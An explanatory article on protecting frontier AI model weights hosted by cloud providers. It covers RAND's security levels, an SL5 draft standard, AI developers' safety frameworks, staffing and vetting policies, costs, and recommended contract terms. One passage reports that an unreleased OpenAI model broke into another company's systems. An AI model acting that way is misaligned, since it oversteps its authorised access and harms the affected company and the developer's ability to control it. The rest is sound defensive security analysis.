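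A full SOC 2 report includes the company's own description of its system, which often names the offices and data centers the audit covered. Prospective customers can read Nebius's report if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, but it isn't public. An ISO 27001 certificate is much shorter and usually describes the scope of the audit, sometimes with a list of sites. A listed site falls within the company's security system, but its staff may have no access to GPU servers.

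A provider may also leave its suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 report, as long as the report makes this clear. If Nebius did this for a rented building, a developer would need the landlord's report to learn how the landlord screens the guards and technicians there.

Some public listings involve even less outside checking. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Nebius B.V* is at level 1, which is for self-assessments. It is based on a questionnaire that providers answer with yes, no or not applicable, with space to explain. A provider could truthfully answer yes when asked about background checks without explaining that the checks were much more thorough in one country than in another.

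## What should a model developer require of its cloud provider?

Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 27001 certificate limits where a provider's support staff can work, so a developer that wants such limits has to put them in its contract. How strict they should be depends on who might try to steal the model, because terms that would stop a bribed support agent may do little against an intelligence service.

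### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for matching defenses to attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for which the research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a system could probably withstand. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures on staff and access |
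|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers, logged visitors, a review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat program, more than one approver for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | "Preventing third-party access", integrity tests of employees, confidential computing |
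| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network |

RAND's security levels first include measures against insiders at SL3. SL2 has none, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 also requires suppliers' security to match the developer's own. A developer that vets its researchers carefully but knows nothing about its provider's storage engineers would have trouble meeting that requirement.

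The more practical reading of RAND's SL4 phrase "preventing third-party access" is that outsiders, including a cloud provider's engineers, may work on the servers as long as they cannot reach the weights. The phrase could instead rule out those engineers altogether, since they are third parties. But RAND also wants developers at SL4 to use confidential computing, which would matter less if no outsider could access the machines.

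RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the "low tens", while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or unworkable. A provider's support teams could reach that limit on their own. If storage, cluster and hardware engineers each provide 24-hour support with Google's suggested minimum of six people at each of two sites, that makes 36 people, not counting the developer's own researchers. A developer that wants a short list therefore has to keep the provider's staff from accessing the decryption keys, however carefully the provider chooses its staff.

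No provider can yet show a certificate for any of these levels, because RAND wrote them as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. Several are being developed. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework. That month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a first draft of NIST guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, so providers can't yet be assessed against it.

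The most detailed work concerns the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI developers. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. MATS, a research training program, reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

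The draft sorts staff into five tiers by level of access. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. A vendor's technician needs a top-tier escort throughout the visit, and someone must log everything the technician does. This resembles Microsoft's escort program, but with much more thoroughly vetted escorts. The entry rule specifies the escort's clearance but not their technical skill, and the escorts' technical skill was the weak point in Microsoft's program.

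These tiers are based on private vetting, not government clearances. Staff fill in a private version of the government's background form, and those in the top two tiers are also interviewed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that developers may need the government's help. A developer cannot simply require its provider's technicians to hold government clearances, because an applicant needs a government sponsor and an official reason to see classified information, according to a RAND guide to federal vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would work on personnel and facility security as well as hardware and software.

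### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have promised

None of these three developers appears to have made an explicit public promise about its cloud providers' employees and contractors. They may have privately negotiated terms covering these workers, but outsiders cannot check.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. For more dangerous models, such as those that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone, because it argues that a developer that paused while less careful rivals went ahead could leave the world less safe.

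The recommendations cover "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". Anthropic probably had its own organization in mind, because the passage goes on to discuss how to stop employees and contractors, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's usage rules. However, a provider's cluster engineer might also count as one of the "other insiders".

An earlier version of the policy was more specific about which attackers ASL-3 covered. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes a list that included internal employees and corporate espionage teams but left out "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The post argues that the corporate teams must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If so, Anthropic committed to withstand a cloud company that spied on it for commercial advantage, but not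 necessarily an engineer at that company whom a foreign government had coerced. Concern about offshore staff centers on the second case. Anthropic's current commitment is to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which may still be unable to withstand such an engineer.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the level for misuse risks is now "2+", meaning RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The 2025 version recommended its highest protections, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

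Google can also accept a lower level of security if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google runs its own cloud, so many of the people who maintain its clusters are its employees, and measures against insiders should cover them. The rules for accepting a risk do not treat contractors separately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before the company deploys a highly capable model. For the most dangerous models, it also requires them during development. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version wanted OpenAI to specify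 which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI counts a cloud provider's engineer as a threat.

OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to the outside organizations that test its models for serious risks. It could do the same for the companies that host its weights, which usually hold them for much longer than the testers do.

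### Four ways to choose the staff

A developer could limit support work to citizens or residents of a country it trusts. This makes most of the staff harder for a hostile government to reach and subject to courts that the developer can use. It also gives the commercial copy of a model protection closer to what a government copy gets. But the rule doesn't limit how much each person can access. Linwei Ding would have passed a residence test, and the Americans who sold information to suspected Chinese operatives would also have passed a citizenship test.

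A looser policy would accept anyone outside a few named adversary states, as the defense act does for the Pentagon's clouds. It addresses the strongest argument for restricting location, that an engineer in Shanghai cannot safely refuse a demand from state security, and still lets a provider use staff in Dublin or Hyderabad during the American night. It would be fairly cheap for providers, since many have no support staff in those states. Its weakness is that someone has to keep the list up to date and check where people really are, which laptop farms make difficult.

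The third policy relies on technical controls, regardless of where staff are located. Any of the provider's staff can restart a server, but none can read its memory, and only the developer controls the decryption keys. Of the four policies, this one does the most to limit what a bribed, coerced or deceived engineer could take. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, although in 2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. NVIDIA's newer chips have since made it usable for serving models, but it still slows training and remains vulnerable to physical attacks.

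The developer could also run the site with its own employees. It would then decide whom to hire, how closely to monitor them and when to dismiss them, without relying on a contractor's description of its controls. This is expensive and requires skills that few AI companies have. Insider risk would also remain, because the developer's employees would replace the provider's, and Ding stole from his own employer. Chip and cooling vendors would still need to visit occasionally.

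Such a site is easier to manage if people have less reason to enter it. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) outline a special-purpose design with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could already build highly secure sites for running finished models with proven technology. Because these sites limit connections, software and entry, they are suitable for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for most commercial services.

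### Clouds that already restrict their staff

A large cloud provider can restrict support by residence, as AWS does. In January 2026 it opened its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers and systems, starting in Brandenburg, Germany. AWS allows only EU residents working in the EU to operate it, and plans to move gradually to EU citizens. It has promised authorized staff there access to a copy of the source code, so that they could keep the service running if they were cut off from the rest of the company. AWS has long used US citizens in the United States to run its GovCloud regions for government customers.

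A provider can sell a smaller version of this restriction as a feature without building a separate cloud. Google Cloud, for example, has an option to limit contractors' support to certain countries.

These examples are good evidence that a provider can staff storage, databases and ordinary servers locally, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a frontier training cluster, which relies on rarer skills and breaks several times a day. The EU also has about 450 million residents to recruit from, so a rule that works there might fail in a small country. A local team mostly runs software that colleagues elsewhere wrote. Access to the source code lets the team inspect and repair that software, but checking every update for a hidden flaw would be a much larger job.

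### Money, delays and missing experts

The extra staff would cost little relative to a large customer's contract. Suppose a provider had to hire storage, cluster and hardware teams in one country, each with the eight people that Google suggests for a single site, at $400,000 per person per year. The 24 engineers would cost $9.6 million a year. A $1 billion contract like Reflection's with Nebius, if it ran for four years, would be worth $250 million a year, so the teams would add just under 4%. The net increase would be smaller, because the provider would otherwise pay staff abroad. For a startup renting 100 GPUs, the same teams would be far too expensive unless many customers shared them.

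Covering the night is awkward but manageable. If engineers in Seattle worked until 11 p.m. and colleagues in New York started at 6 a.m., people on call at home would have to cover only the four hours between. A developer that also trusted staff in Australia or Ireland could cover those hours without night shifts.

Slower repair matters less for a single server than for the systems that the whole cluster shares. If restrictions on technicians added a full day to every repair, a cluster of 4,000 servers with the failure rates IBM reported would have about three to seven more servers out of use at any time, or less than 0.2%. A provider can cover that with spares. But if the storage system or job scheduler fails and a qualified engineer takes an extra hour to respond, 32,000 GPUs may sit idle for that hour, which costs $96,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU per hour. A sensible contract would therefore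 be strict about who repairs individual servers and would require the provider to train enough approved people for the shared systems.

The approved engineers will still be unable to fix some faults, because the person who wrote the software and understands it may live in a country that the developer has excluded. The provider can often reproduce the fault on a test cluster that has never held the weights and let that person work there freely. If the fault appears only on the live system, the expert can explain the repair to an approved engineer, who writes the commands instead of pasting the expert's. This is slower, but it requires the approved engineer to understand the repair. At SL5 the developer would sometimes have to accept a longer outage, because RAND puts security ahead of availability at that level, even for a critical fault.

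### Can a contract specify nationality?

A developer that demands "US citizens only" may be asking its provider to break the law. American employers generally may not reject citizens, recent permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status. The law makes an exception where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires a restriction. The Pentagon's rules can qualify a provider for that exception, but an AI developer's private contract is not a government contract. Separate laws forbid discrimination by national origin, and other countries have their own rules.

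A term based on where people work is safer than one based on nationality, though it wouldn't cover staff who could be pressured through family abroad. Individual vetting addresses that risk better than a passport check, provided it looks at a person's actual circumstances and not their ancestry. Export controls and data-security laws may separately limit who can see particular technology or data, whatever the developer and provider agree.

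### Which policy could meet which level?

RAND doesn't rate staffing policies, so the judgments in this table are inferences from RAND's definitions and the SL5 draft. They assume the developer also takes the other measures each level requires.

| Policy | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a trusted country | Plausible if access is narrow | Only with strong technical controls | No |
| Anyone outside adversary states | Plausible if access is narrow | Only with strong technical controls | No |
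| Anyone, behind technical controls | Plausible | Doubtful without limits on who enters the building | No |
| The developer's own staff | Plausible | Plausible with strong technical controls | Necessary or close to it, but not enough |

At SL3, the likely attackers are criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, who can operate almost anywhere. A developer therefore gains more from narrowing access and requiring a second approver than from choosing which country the provider's staff work in. The bribery of Coinbase's support agents was an SL3 problem that a nationality rule would have handled badly.

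RAND's security level 4 (SL4) is the first meant to stop state agencies, and it covers operations that they can carry out more than 100 times a year. Pressuring an engineer who lives in the agency's own country would be easy by that standard. For remote staff, the best combination is therefore to exclude anyone in an adversary state and deny everyone else access to readable weights. Technicians who handle the hardware need stricter selection than remote engineers, because chipmakers do not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks. A trusted-country rule adds more protection for these technicians' work than for that of remote engineers who can only choose repairs from a menu.

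At SL5, offshore engineers cannot log in because the network has no outside connection, so most of the argument about them no longer applies. Staff also cannot paste a script into the machines that hold the weights, because Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there and allow only tested and signed software. Everyone who works on the hardware has to come to the building and be vetted or escorted. An ordinary cloud contract cannot provide this. A provider might still own the building, but the staff inside would have to work under the developer's rules.

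RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. It also warned that strong security around one copy of the weights does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If a developer trains a model at an SL4 site and then serves it from three ordinary clouds, the weights are only as secure as the weakest of those clouds.

### Terms to put in the contract

The Pentagon's revised rules are a useful starting point because they address failures that have already happened. A developer can adapt them without waiting for an AI-specific standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation, recommends building on a proven baseline, and NIST's catalog already has controls for dual approval, escorted entry and passing security terms down to subcontractors. The middle column of the table below lists promises that a provider could keep while leaving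 the developer exposed.

| Subject | A promise with a gap | A better term |
|---|---|---|
| Staff locations | "Your data stays in the United States" | A list of every country from which someone can log in, direct a session or see diagnostics, with the number of people in each role |
| Subcontractors | A list of companies that process personal data | Every company whose staff can reach the servers or their parts, including group companies, landlords and repair firms |
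| Supervisors | "A screened operator escorts unscreened staff" | A supervisor qualified in the system under repair, who passes practical tests |
| Session logs | "We log all access" | Both people's identities and locations, every command and the full text of any script, with a copy sent to the developer |
| Diagnostic data | "Support staff do not need customer data" | A short list of data that may go abroad, with everything else kept in approved countries |
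| Changes | Notice of new third-party subprocessors | Notice before any new country, employer or type of access, with a right to refuse |
| Audit | An annual SOC 2 report | An auditor whom the developer chooses, with access to session records and staff |

The provider could test supervisors by slipping harmless fake attacks into real sessions, such as a restart script that also tries to create an account with no privileges, and counting how many the supervisors stop. Even supervisors who catch 20 out of 20 fakes could still be missing up to about 14% of them in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. The provider therefore needs to keep testing for as long as it runs these sessions.

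The developer should require a definition of diagnostic data, because this data can include model weights. When a program crashes, the server may save a copy of its memory for engineers to examine, and on a GPU server that copy can contain parts of the weights. Error codes, temperatures and part numbers can safely go to almost anyone, but only approved staff should see memory copies, training code and shared screens. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the techniques behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An engineer helping with a slow training run could therefore learn something valuable without access to the weights.

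Providers will have reasonable objections to some of these requirements. A European company may not want to give a customer its employees' names. It could give permanent staff numbers instead, as long as it must identify the person if the developer investigates. A list of staff by country could help a spy decide whom to approach, so the developer should keep it confidential. No provider can give a month's notice before calling in an expert during an outage, so the contract could allow exceptions if the provider reports them within a day and the developer can review the session.

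The terms must also apply to the provider's suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want the main contractor to pass security requirements on to its subcontractors, with checks that extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. For a GPU cloud in a rented building, these requirements would cover the landlord's guards and technicians, and the firm that repairs returned servers. The developer should find out whether the landlord will allow an audit before it sends the weights there.

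Large developers can probably get much of this, because a provider will do a lot to win a billion-dollar customer. A small developer may have to choose from the options a provider already sells, and should ask first for the list of locations and control of its own keys. No developer should rely on compensation after a breach, because money can't recover stolen weights. The contract should let the developer suspend a person's or a country's access immediately, on suspicion alone, and move its weights elsewhere if the provider refuses.
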